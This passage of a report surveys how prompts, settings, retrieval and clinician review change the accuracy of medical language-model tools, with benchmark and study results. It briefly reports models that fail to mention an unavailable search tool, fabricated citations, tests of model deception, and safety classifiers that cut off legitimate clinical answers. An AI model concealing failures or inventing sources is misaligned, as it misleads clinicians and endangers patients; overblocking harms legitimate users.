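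The fourth model, Darwin, is available only to selected institutions and researchers. OpenEvidence reported that Darwin answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, or about two, five and six wrong answers. Darwin also came first on NOHARM and two other benchmarks. OpenEvidence cautioned that the models worked alone, whereas in practice an answer is good if it helps a physician make a better decision. This caveat applies equally to both June studies.

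## Prompts, settings and product software

OpenEvidence does not disclose its base models, so outsiders cannot work out what its software adds to them. OpenAI has published figures that make this possible for a rival product. On the HealthBench Professional benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 out of 100 alone and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, as The Decoder reported when the product launched in April 2026. In the earlier notation, the configuration's effect d(GPT-5.4) is 10.9 points.

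### ChatGPT for Clinicians and GPT-5.4 alone

HealthBench Professional contains 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent benchmark paper that reuses them. Like HealthBench, it has physician-written criteria for each reply, but the person asking is always a clinician. The conversations cover consultations, documentation and medical research.

Of the six bare models in The Decoder's chart, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 48.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro was fifth at 43.8, and Grok 4.20 was last at 36.1. Putting GPT-5.4 into the product raised its score by about two and a half times the 4.3-point gap between the first and fifth models. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

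The product runs on the same model. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health, told CNET that it was GPT-5.4 in a separate harness (the software around a model) with custom tools, according to *OpenAI Made a Special ChatGPT for Your Doctor*. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists a search of medical sources with citations, longer literature reviews, starter prompts written for clinicians, and "skills", or ready-made workflows for tasks such as referral letters. The 10.9 points are the combined effect of all these additions. Measuring each one's effect separately would take further runs, for instance with the search switched off.

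The gain may be smaller in ordinary use. OpenAI built both the benchmark and the product. About a third of the cases come from doctors who were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. Software that corrects known weaknesses can improve replies more on such cases than on routine questions. Before launch, doctors also tried the product in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the replies safe and accurate. This is reassuring about the product, but without the same rating for GPT-5.4 alone, it doesn't show what the software contributed.

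### What a system prompt contains

A clinical system prompt usually sets a role, a task, an output template, and rules for when to refuse or ask a question. For example, a prompt for an emergency department might give the model the role of assistant to the triage nurse and the task of assigning each patient one of five urgency levels. The template could put the urgency level first, then a one-sentence reason, then any missing measurements. A rule might require the model to ask for the oxygen saturation if nobody has recorded it.

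The role affects the vocabulary and how much the reply explains. The template affects what a hurried reader sees, including how many options. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025) asked models for the three specialties most likely to handle each patient. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only the patient's details and symptoms, about 78% of its individual suggestions were right, but at least one of the three was right for 88% of patients. A template that allowed only one specialty would have hidden some of those correct answers.

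Rules for when a tool should ask for missing information are harder to judge from a benchmark. In practice, a nurse asked for a missing oxygen reading would supply it. Nobody answers the model's reply on HealthBench, so a tool that asks for the reading earns credit only if the criteria for that case reward the question.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, all of OpenAI's own products include a standard developer prompt meant to prevent certain kinds of deception. OpenAI left this prompt out when it tested how often the model deceives users. A hospital that builds its own tool on the same model has to write an equivalent.

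### Temperature, reasoning effort, search and answer length

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Temperature, T, controls how strongly the choice favors the more likely tokens. If one token is three times as likely as another at T = 1, the odds between them at temperature T are 3^(1/T) to 1. At T = 0.7 that is about 4.8 to 1, and at 0.1, the setting in Penda's trial, about 59,000 to 1. A clinician who repeats a question at low temperature may therefore get the same wrong answer each time.

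Reasoning effort controls how much text a model produces for itself before it replies. A published score may come from a different setting than the one used in the clinic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* says the company runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which match the vast majority of use, and capability tests at maximum effort. Effort may make only a modest difference on health questions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model, performs about as well on health as the company's frontier models. However, OpenAI also believes that differences between frontier models on the original HealthBench are close to being mostly noise, so similar scores on it are weak evidence that effort doesn't matter.

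Web search lets the model use sources newer than its training data, but the search can fail, and the reply may not mention it. OpenAI gave its models a task that needed search while the search tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Neither model had the standard developer prompt in this test. A clinical tool would be safer if its own software detected failed searches and displayed a notice, whichever model it used.

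Answer length changes both the reading time and the score, because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a correction for this. On HealthBench Professional it is:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.4 had a raw score of 51.9, and its replies averaged 3,308 characters. Adjusting for length gives the 48.1 in The Decoder's chart. The product's 59.0 is presumably adjusted too, so longer answers are unlikely to explain much of its lead.

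OpenAI derived the correction by running several of its models at different verbosity settings, so it also estimates how much that setting changes the score. On the original HealthBench, every 500 extra characters added 2.99 points, so a setting that adds 1,000 characters raises the raw score by about 6 points. This can distort rankings. Among the five OpenAI models in the card, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw HealthBench score (64.2) and the lowest adjusted score (50.9).

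Output checks can stop a reply altogether. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in sensitive domains and can interrupt an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can cause friction for harmless users. Its tests of disallowed content run without the system-level safeguards, so they do not measure how often a clinician with a legitimate question, for example about a dangerous pathogen, would have the answer cut off.

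Because so many settings matter, a score is hard to interpret unless they are reported. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building clinical models, reports them well. Its HealthBench run of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b used low reasoning effort, a temperature of 0.7, no system prompt, and a limit of 4,096 tokens for reasoning and answer together. The researchers used a different grader from OpenAI's, so they do not compare their scores with published ones. Even a model's own developer can get the settings wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores because the earlier runs were misconfigured.

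### Vital signs and the triage study

The software also controls which parts of the record reach the model. Gaber and colleagues tested different inputs using 2,000 real emergency department cases from a Boston hospital's research database. In the general-user setting, the model received personal details and symptoms, as if a patient were typing at home. In the clinical-user setting, it also received the first readings of temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. They tested three Anthropic models on their own (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku) and one of them with a literature search. These models are now old, but few studies test several models with several inputs so neatly.

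The models predicted each patient's level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (can safely wait). The researchers counted exact matches and used a looser measure, range accuracy, that also accepted predictions one level too urgent. Predictions for level 1 patients still had to match exactly.

| Model alone | Exact match, general → clinical | Range accuracy, general → clinical |
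|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.20% → 64.40% | 82.80% → 82.40% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 58.35% → 61.65% | 74.40% → 74.55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57.70% → 59.00% | 71.80% → 66.15% |

Adding five vital signs increased every model's exact matches by 1.3 to 3.3 points, but it reduced range accuracy, the more forgiving measure, by 5.65 points for Haiku, the smallest model. Out of 2,000 patients, Haiku placed 26 more at exactly the right level of urgency, but it placed 113 more outside the accepted range, at a level either too low or much too high. A developer who tested only Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not have seen this decline.

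Vital signs made almost no difference to diagnosis. The share of suggested diagnoses that matched changed by at most 0.34 points in any model, while the best and worst models differed by about 3 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models tested, also graded the diagnoses, which may have biased the scores, although four clinicians checked a sample.

### Comparing the effect of software with the effect of the model

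The next table shows these results alongside a test from the GPT-6 Astra card. In that test, OpenAI added a confirmation policy to the instructions, specifying when the model must stop and get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. The tasks were office work such as email and sales, so the test is evidence about instructions in general, not about medicine.

| Test | Change with the model fixed | Effect, in points | Gap between best and worst model, in points |
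|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | ChatGPT for Clinicians around GPT-5.4 | +10.9 | 12.0 among six bare models, 4.3 among the top five |
| Triage, exact match | Vital signs added | +1.3 to +3.3 | 4.5 without vital signs, 5.4 with them |
| Triage, range accuracy | Vital signs added | −5.65 to +0.15 | 11.0 without vital signs, 16.3 with them |
| Office tasks, rate of bad outcomes | Confirmation policy added | −0.4 to −12.5 | 16.3 without the policy, 5.0 with it |

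Whether prompts or models matter more depends on what is changed and which models are compared. In the triage study, the model mattered more than the input, but the change to the input was only five extra numbers. On HealthBench Professional, the software mattered more than the choice among the five best models, which is unsurprising because it added a search engine and a set of clinical workflows. Leaving out Grok also shrinks the gap between models by almost two-thirds.

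None of these tests changes only the wording of a clinical prompt. The office test comes closest, and the policy affected its four models very differently. It cut the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 19.7% to 7.2% for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. The policy therefore reversed which of these two models was safer, though the margin was small both with and without it.

### Whether better models make prompt work unnecessary

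Many engineers suspect that the next model will make careful prompting obsolete. Medprompt is the best-known medical example of such prompting. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft used it to raise GPT-4's MedQA score from 81.7% to 90.2% without changing the model. For each test question, their software found similar practice questions and put them in the prompt, with worked reasoning that GPT-4 had written. It then ran the question several times with the answer options shuffled and chose the most common answer.

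A year later, in *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Nori and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering. Without any of Medprompt's steps, o1-preview beat GPT-4 with Medprompt, and adding worked examples to its prompt tended to lower its performance. The new model had learned in training much of what Medprompt had added to GPT-4.

Something similar seems to have happened to ChatGPT for Clinicians. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional inside the product in April 2026. Less than three months later, in July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 without the product's software, and GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 alone in September. OpenAI has also moved some instructions into training. It had given earlier models an extra prompt to be careful not to overwrite users' files, and it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without the prompt. Sol matched GPT-5.5 on a combined measure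 of finishing the task and leaving the files intact. The confirmation policy, which helped Sol so much, reduced Astra's rate of bad outcomes only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

But these comparisons don't show that the product software is now useless. Sol's 60.5 is S(Sol,bare), and a buyer in July needed to know whether S(Sol,c) was higher. The HealthBench tables in the two system cards compare only models, so they don't show whether it was. OpenAI evidently expects software to remain useful, since it upgraded the clinical search and added more than 20 healthcare plugins in November, as Pennic reported in *HLTH26* (2026). MedQA is also a poor test of prompting today, because top scores are around 99% and even a perfect prompt could add only about one point.

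The confirmation policy gave Astra a small overall gain but a larger one on unauthorized transactions, which fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. OpenAI still supplies the policy to users by default. One reason to keep such rules in the prompt is that a developer can change them quickly and adapt them to a particular customer without retraining the model.

The evidence is consistent with a distinction between two kinds of prompt instructions. Instructions that guide a model's reasoning, such as Medprompt's worked examples, become less useful as models improve. Those that supply local facts and decisions should stay useful for longer, because even a better model lacks information about which drugs a clinic stocks or how many false alarms its staff will tolerate. Penda's prompt contains many instructions of this second kind.

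## The knowledge base and retrieval

Penda's prompt has room for a summary of one clinic network's guidelines, but the medical literature, a large hospital's protocols or a patient's complete record would be too long to include in every prompt. Tools that draw on these sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Tests in 2025 and 2026 show that RAG can make answers more or less accurate depending on the base model, although developers usually expect it to improve accuracy.

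### From a question to a cited answer

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) surveyed 35 medical RAG studies and built a pipeline from the components those studies commonly used. One of the patient questions they ran through it was whether poison ivy is contagious.

Before any question arrives, software splits the documents into passages and indexes them for fast searching. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. A dense index uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The Yale knowledge base held 23.9 million PubMed articles, 18 textbooks, a clinical reference work, guidelines from nine organizations and 29.9 million passages from Wikipedia.

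Next, the tool needs a query. Some tools first check whether the question requires a search, a step that *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) calls query classification. The Yale pipeline always searched, using the patient's own words as the query. A program called a retriever then ranked the passages by their similarity to the query. For the poison ivy question, it returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character.

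The software keeps the top k passages (16 in this study) and adds them to the prompt. The model then selects which of those to rely on, writes the answer and cites its sources. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, included the comic-book material in its reply.

### Precision, coverage and miss rate

To measure retrieval, Kim and colleagues started from must-have statements, the individual facts that an adequate answer has to contain. A passage is relevant if it supports at least one of them, even partially. Three measures follow:

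- Precision at k is the share of the top k passages that are relevant.
- Coverage at k is the share of must-have statements that at least one of the top k passages supports.
- The miss rate at k is the share of queries for which none of the top k passages is relevant.

In an invented example, a tool retrieves four passages for each of three queries, and each query has four must-have statements.

| Query | Relevant passages | Statements supported | Precision | Coverage |
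|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 50% | 25% |
| B | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 25% | 75% |
| C | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | | 25% | 33% |

The miss rate is one query in three, or 33%. Query A has the higher precision but the lower coverage, because its two relevant passages repeat the same fact. Retrieving more passages would probably raise coverage, but it would also add more irrelevant text to the model's input.

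### An expert review of 200 queries

The Yale team used 100 real patient questions and 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without RAG, producing 800 answers. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 annotations. Nine medical students compared passages and citations with the 1,924 must-have statements, and nine residents and fellows judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used RAG.

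Of the top 16 passages, 21.8% were relevant, or about 3.5 per query. For 31% of queries, none of the 16 was relevant. This miss rate was higher for examination-style questions (37%) than for patient questions (25%). An examination question describes a patient at length, and the fact that distinguishes one diagnosis from another may share few words with the description. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. These figures use a strict standard that counts a passage on the right disease as irrelevant if it lacks the required facts.

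GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages that the search had found, and Llama cited 27.4%. More than half of the passages each model cited were irrelevant. Of Llama's references, 34.5% did not match any retrieved passage. The researchers looked for a sample of those and could not confirm the existence of 77.2%.

Adding RAG lowered every measure of answer quality:

| Change with conventional RAG, in points | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
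|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Factual statements, as a share of all statements | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Must-have statements covered | −0.3 | −5.3 |

With RAG, GPT-4o's share of error-free answers fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, a drop of 12 answers out of 200. Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, or two answers. Most of these changes are too small to mean much individually, and the experts agreed only moderately about factuality. But there is no sign of the improvement RAG is supposed to bring.

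The annotations also suggest when RAG made answers worse. When the search found a passage supporting a must-have statement and Llama cited it, its coverage of such statements rose from 51.9% without RAG to 57.1% with it. When no passage supported the statement, coverage fell from 46.7% to 39.4%. Llama apparently left out some facts that it could state without the passages. Citing the wrong passage could also introduce errors. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety.

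### Nine models with and without retrieval

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both weaknesses. In their enhanced RAG, the model first answers without searching, and the software uses this draft as the search query. A filter trained on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgments then removes passages that do not seem to contain the needed evidence. Writing the draft takes time, which would matter in a tool like Penda's.

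The team tested nine models on 2,374 new questions from five medical question sets. All except GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are open-weight. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the change from the model's score without RAG in parentheses.

| Model | No RAG | Conventional RAG | Enhanced RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 (+2.1) | 60.5 (+6.6) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 (+0.7) | 68.6 (+2.6) |
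| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 (−0.3) | 73.3 (+3.1) |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 (−1.1) | 72.0 (+0.6) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 (−1.4) | 73.3 (+1.3) |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 (+0.2) | 76.2 (+0.5) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 (−0.7) | 77.8 (+1.5) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 (−2.0) | 77.2 (−1.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 (−2.6) | 81.5 (−1.0) |

Conventional RAG lowered the scores of six of the nine models. Enhanced RAG produced higher scores than conventional RAG for all nine, but the two strongest models still scored highest without retrieval.

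This is a measured example of the interaction defined earlier. With conventional RAG, d(Llama-3.1-8B) is 2.1 and d(GPT-5.4) is −2.6, so GPT-5.4's lead over Llama-3.1-8B falls by 4.7 points, from 28.6 to 23.9. GPT-5.4 still leads by a wide margin, but some models with closer scores change order with enhanced RAG, although chance could explain these small reversals. Qwen3.5-27B goes from leading gpt-oss-120b by 1.9 points without retrieval to trailing it by 0.6 with enhanced RAG, and MedGemma-27B goes from leading gpt-oss-20b by 1.2 points to trailing it by 1.3 under the same conditions.

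*MRAG* (2026), a benchmark study of older models, contains another reversal. Without retrieval, the medical model Meditron beat the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B on multiple-choice tasks. With retrieval, Qwen2.5-72B won on those tasks and on both other task groups.

GPT-5.4 lost more on 1,278 JAMA Clinical Challenges, which are published case puzzles with four possible answers. Its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.4% with conventional RAG and to 84.4% with enhanced RAG. Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.3 percentage points with conventional RAG and gained 5.0 with enhanced RAG. Enhanced RAG helped Llama more on 2,019 real dermatology consultations, where the share of cases in which its first diagnosis matched the record rose by 10.5 points. The team could not give these confidential records to GPT-4o or GPT-5.4, so this more realistic test does not show how retrieval affects the strongest models.

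The enhanced pipeline remained unreliable even for Llama. In a sample of JAMA cases, 36.3% of the passages it cited were irrelevant. In one pediatric case, the draft answer favored parvovirus, so the search focused on parvovirus and returned no evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. The base model writes the search query in this design, so replacing the model also changes what the tool finds.

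### Why stronger models gained less

Kim and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already learned most of what common medical knowledge bases contain, so a relevant passage adds little, while an irrelevant one can still cause errors. Memorization of the test questions could produce a similar pattern by inflating the scores models get when they answer without retrieval. The team flagged a few items that showed signs of memorization and got similar results after excluding them.

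The strength of the base model is probably only part of the explanation, because the same search helped the same model on one set of questions and hurt it on another. With conventional RAG, Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.1 points on average, but it lost 3.6 on MedQA and gained 9.2 on MedMCQA, another examination set.

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, found nearly the opposite relation between model size and the effect of retrieval. They tested five open-weight models with four retrieval methods and four knowledge bases. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval lowered the three small models' scores by 1.9 to 7.1 points, depending on the model and knowledge base. For the two large models, the effect ranged from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell with retrieval in this study. Without retrieval, it had scored 83.8% on MedQA, compared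 with 67.2% in the Yale test, so the two setups must differ in more than retrieval.

They also selected 100 research questions for which, according to an LLM judge, every retrieval method had found enough information to answer correctly. With keyword retrieval, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 41% to 66%, while Qwen2.5-72B went from 38% to 35%. The effect of retrieval differed by 28 points, although the models are about the same size and had similar scores without it. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, Llama-3.1-70B fell to 26%, well below the 41% it scored with no documents. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that models vary in how well they use evidence, not just in how much they already know.

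Since neither a model's size nor its score without RAG reliably predicts the effect of adding RAG, Kim and colleagues seem right to recommend comparing a RAG system with the same model without RAG, on data like those it will be used on. They also recommend repeating the comparison whenever the model, retriever, knowledge base or intended use changes. Their results show why a change of knowledge base calls for a new comparison. With enhanced RAG and either Llama model, the combined knowledge base improved results on every type of question, but searching Wikipedia alone or the medical references alone lowered accuracy on the JAMA cases.

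### New guidelines and local protocols

Other studies are more favorable to retrieval. *RAG-X* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which adding retrieval multiplied the odds of good performance by 1.35. For a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, that would raise accuracy to about 76%. Public question sets may also understate the benefit, because they mostly test established knowledge that was already covered in the models' training data.

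Retrieval can help greatly when the correct answer depends on a particular document. *Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines* (2025) describes a tool that recommends scans according to the American College of Radiology's criteria. GPT-4.1 had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness, with a maximum of 1) of 0.879 with retrieval and 0.486 without it. Retrieval was especially useful because the test rewarded agreement with the same guidelines that the tool searched, but such a test is appropriate for a hospital that wants its doctors to follow those guidelines.

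Models working from memory are particularly weak on recent guidelines. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 questions about recommendations that had changed between editions of a guideline. The models' accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. The researchers suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in training text because fewer publications have cited them. If so, a model with a later cutoff would still know last year's guidelines less well than older ones. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) reports a similar bias in eight models, using 512 questions whose answers had changed as evidence accumulated.

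Search tools only sometimes helped models give up-to-date recommendations. In Guan's study, GPT-5 gained 5.6 points on this measure with one set of search tools, ToolUniverse, and lost 3.15 with another, Biomni. GPT-4.1 lost 1.2 points with ToolUniverse and gained 1.1 with Biomni. A buyer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about ToolUniverse depending on which model they tested it with. In one failure the researchers examined, the tool found the right guideline, but a web search added documents that conflicted with it.

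In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models without requiring them to search for evidence. They gave each model an old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for the new recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, reflected the change in 98.0% of 1,709 cases but incorporated all of its clinically important parts in only 77.9%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 87.4% and 50.7%. In a typical failure, a model recommended the new treatment but left out which patients it applies to.

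Because some omissions are harmless, two physicians reviewed 300 answers, a roughly random mix with extra cases of the harder kinds of revision. They judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those clinically wrong. Telling a small model, Qwen3-4B, to put the new evidence first raised its clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6% but did not significantly increase the share of complete updates. Stronger models used the supplied text better in this test. A hospital therefore shouldn't conclude from GPT-5.4's losses on question sets that retrieval can't help a strong model.

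Local protocols are a similar reason to use retrieval, because the right antibiotic depends partly on which bacteria are common in an area and which drugs they resist. *An antibiotic chatbot* describes a tool that Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues built for Oxford University Hospitals. It searches the hospitals' own guidelines and runs the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b locally. EMJ's *AI Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Clinical Promise* reports that retrieval from these guidelines can significantly improve the advice, but that the results depended on finding and applying the right sections. The researchers wanted further work before clinical use.

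### Citations that a reader can check

Retrieval can be worthwhile even if it does not raise accuracy, because it gives the reader a source to check. Kim and colleagues note that US regulatory guidance on decision support emphasizes that clinicians should be able to review the basis for certain recommendations themselves. A clinician can hardly do that during a visit if the tool only links to a 200-page guideline.

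In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. For each of 222 questions, all the models received the same retrieved sections of four heart and diabetes guidelines. The share of claims with a genuine quotation that fully supported them ranged from 13.2% for GPT-4.1 mini to 78.3% for GPT-5 mini.

Newer and more capable models were not always better at this. Claude Opus 5 attached real quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quotation it gave mentioned only the aspirin, not the week. A clinician checking that claim would have to look up the timing elsewhere.

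The missing support was often in the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. When the researchers had another model search those sections, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Most models also did better when the prompt required quotations to support every point. Replacing the base model could therefore make a tool's answers much harder to check, even if their accuracy stayed the same, and adjusting the prompt might recover part of the loss. An LLM judge assessed the support, but its verdicts agreed well with two of the researchers' verdicts on a sample of 70.

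### Missed patient records

A model's training may cover the guideline for pneumonia, but it cannot cover a particular patient's past bad reaction to penicillin. If the search misses the only note that mentions the reaction, the model has no other source for it. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* that such omissions will increasingly limit clinical tools.

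They argue that clinicians can check a summary's statements more easily than they can find its omissions. If a summary mentions a heart attack that never happened, the clinician can follow the link to the source note and see that it does not support the claim. But if a summary omits the penicillin reaction, every statement in it may still be correct, and the only sure way to find the omission is to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. All eight clinicians whom the lead author had interviewed so far raised hallucinations as a concern. None had seriously considered omissions until the interviewer brought them up, but all eight then agreed that they were a significant concern.

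Roberts and colleagues also expect language models to improve faster than the search methods they rely on. Many retrieval systems still use keyword ranking or combine it with embeddings. A basic system from the 1960s won the first round of a 2020 competition to search COVID-19 research, but modern methods were clearly ahead by the third round, once their developers had data for tuning them. Search can therefore improve quickly when such data exist, but they are much harder to produce for patient records.

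Another possible solution is to give the model the entire record instead of searching it. Roberts and colleagues accept that models that can take in more text will reduce omissions, but expect records to grow as hospitals share more data. Models can also overlook facts in a long input. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that retrieving the most relevant notes generally worked better than supplying all of them, especially for smaller models. Supplying all the notes worked better for questions that required reasoning over a patient's history. Newer models may handle long records better, so this comparison also needs repeating.

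No one knows how often retrieval from patient records causes harm. Roberts and colleagues know of no large study, which they say is partly because omissions are hard to measure. To calculate what share of the relevant notes a search found, an evaluator must know how many relevant notes exist. For one patient with 2,000 notes and 50 test questions, checking every note against every question would take 100,000 judgments.

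The US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed a shortcut for TREC, its long-running search evaluations. Evaluators run several search systems and judge only the top results from each. Any relevant document that every system ranked too low remains unknown, which can make a search look better than it is. Suppose the evaluators identify eight relevant notes and a hospital's tool finds six of them, for a measured recall of 75%. If another four relevant notes exist that no system found, the tool's true recall is only 50%.

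Even this shortcut requires several search systems and many expert judgments, and a result from one hospital may not apply to another whose records differ. Roberts and colleagues consider it "completely infeasible" for every hospital to run such an evaluation whenever it introduces a tool that searches patient records. An LLM judge could reduce the work but could not replace the experts. If a model could reliably recognize every relevant note, the tool could use that model to search.

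They recommend a mixture of human and automated checking, but leave the proportions to further research. In one method they describe, which resembles the Yale team's must-have statements, an expert lists the facts that a good summary should contain, and an assessor checks which of them appear in the tool's output. A hospital could estimate how often the tool leaves out important facts by doing this for a sample of its own patients, using experts who had read those patients' full records. It would not learn which facts were missing for patients outside the sample.

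## The clinician who checks the output

Most medical LLM tools leave the final decision to clinicians, and hospitals rely on them to catch errors from the model, the prompt and the search. Clinicians miss some of these errors and also reject some correct advice. How often they do each depends partly on the tool, so a tool that is more accurate on its own can lead to more errors after review than a less accurate one.

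### An invented example with two tools

In this invented example, tools X and Y answer the same 1,000 cases. X gets 900 right and Y gets 870. Clinicians check every answer and correct every error they notice. X writes smooth, confident paragraphs, and clinicians notice 30% of its errors. Y shows the evidence beside each recommendation, and they notice 60%. With either tool, they wrongly overrule 2% of the right answers.

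| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 900 | 870 |
| Errors that clinicians correct | 30 of 100 | 78 of 130 |
| Right answers that clinicians overrule | 18 of 900 | about 17 of 870 |
| Right after review | 912 | about 931 |

Review adds 12 correct answers to X's total and about 61 to Y's. The interaction between tool and reviewer described earlier is therefore about −4.9 percentage points, which turns X's 3-point lead into a 1.9-point deficit. X would match Y only if clinicians noticed about 49% of X's errors.

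More generally, let p be the share of answers that are right before review, c the share of errors that clinicians correct, and w the share of right answers that they overrule. The share that are right after review is:

p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

Review helps only if p is below c/(c + w), which for X is 0.30/0.32, or about 94%. If an upgrade raised X's accuracy to 97% and clinicians reviewed its output as before, their review would lower accuracy to about 96%. Their behavior would probably change, though. People who rarely see a tool fail may overrule it less, but they may also stop looking for its errors.

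The calculation can overstate how well reviewers correct errors, because a clinician who notices a mistake may replace it with another one. It also counts trivial and dangerous errors equally.

### Physicians with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as UpToDate and Google, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 scored every part of the answer.

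The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

The researchers and the physicians used GPT-4 differently, so the trial does not show that the physicians ignored better advice. The researchers refined a prompt in advance and pasted in each complete case. The physicians wrote their own questions, and nine of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used an LLM at most once before. The 92% also comes from only 18 answers (three runs of six cases). In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) lists poor prompting, attachment to a first diagnosis and dismissal of correct suggestions as possible explanations, but the trial did not test any of them.

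GPT-4 helped more with decisions about what to do next. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 points higher than those without it.

Later experiments changed how physicians and the model worked together. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes a trial of a customized GPT-4 with a system prompt designed for joint diagnostic work. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan who had first taken a course on using LLMs. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that AI training and collaborative workflows may produce stronger benefits than chatbot access alone. Sánchez's review excluded preprints and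 had one person select its studies, so its claim that the trial by Goh and colleagues is the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis is too strong.

A model's advantage can shrink even more when members of the public use it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through medical scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or with any source they liked. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively, no better than the control group.

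GPT-4o is a commercial model and the other two are open-weight, but none of the three gave its users a measurable advantage over people who looked things up in their own way. The participants were not clinicians, so the study does not measure professional review, but it does show how much of a model's accuracy can be lost when people make decisions by talking to it.
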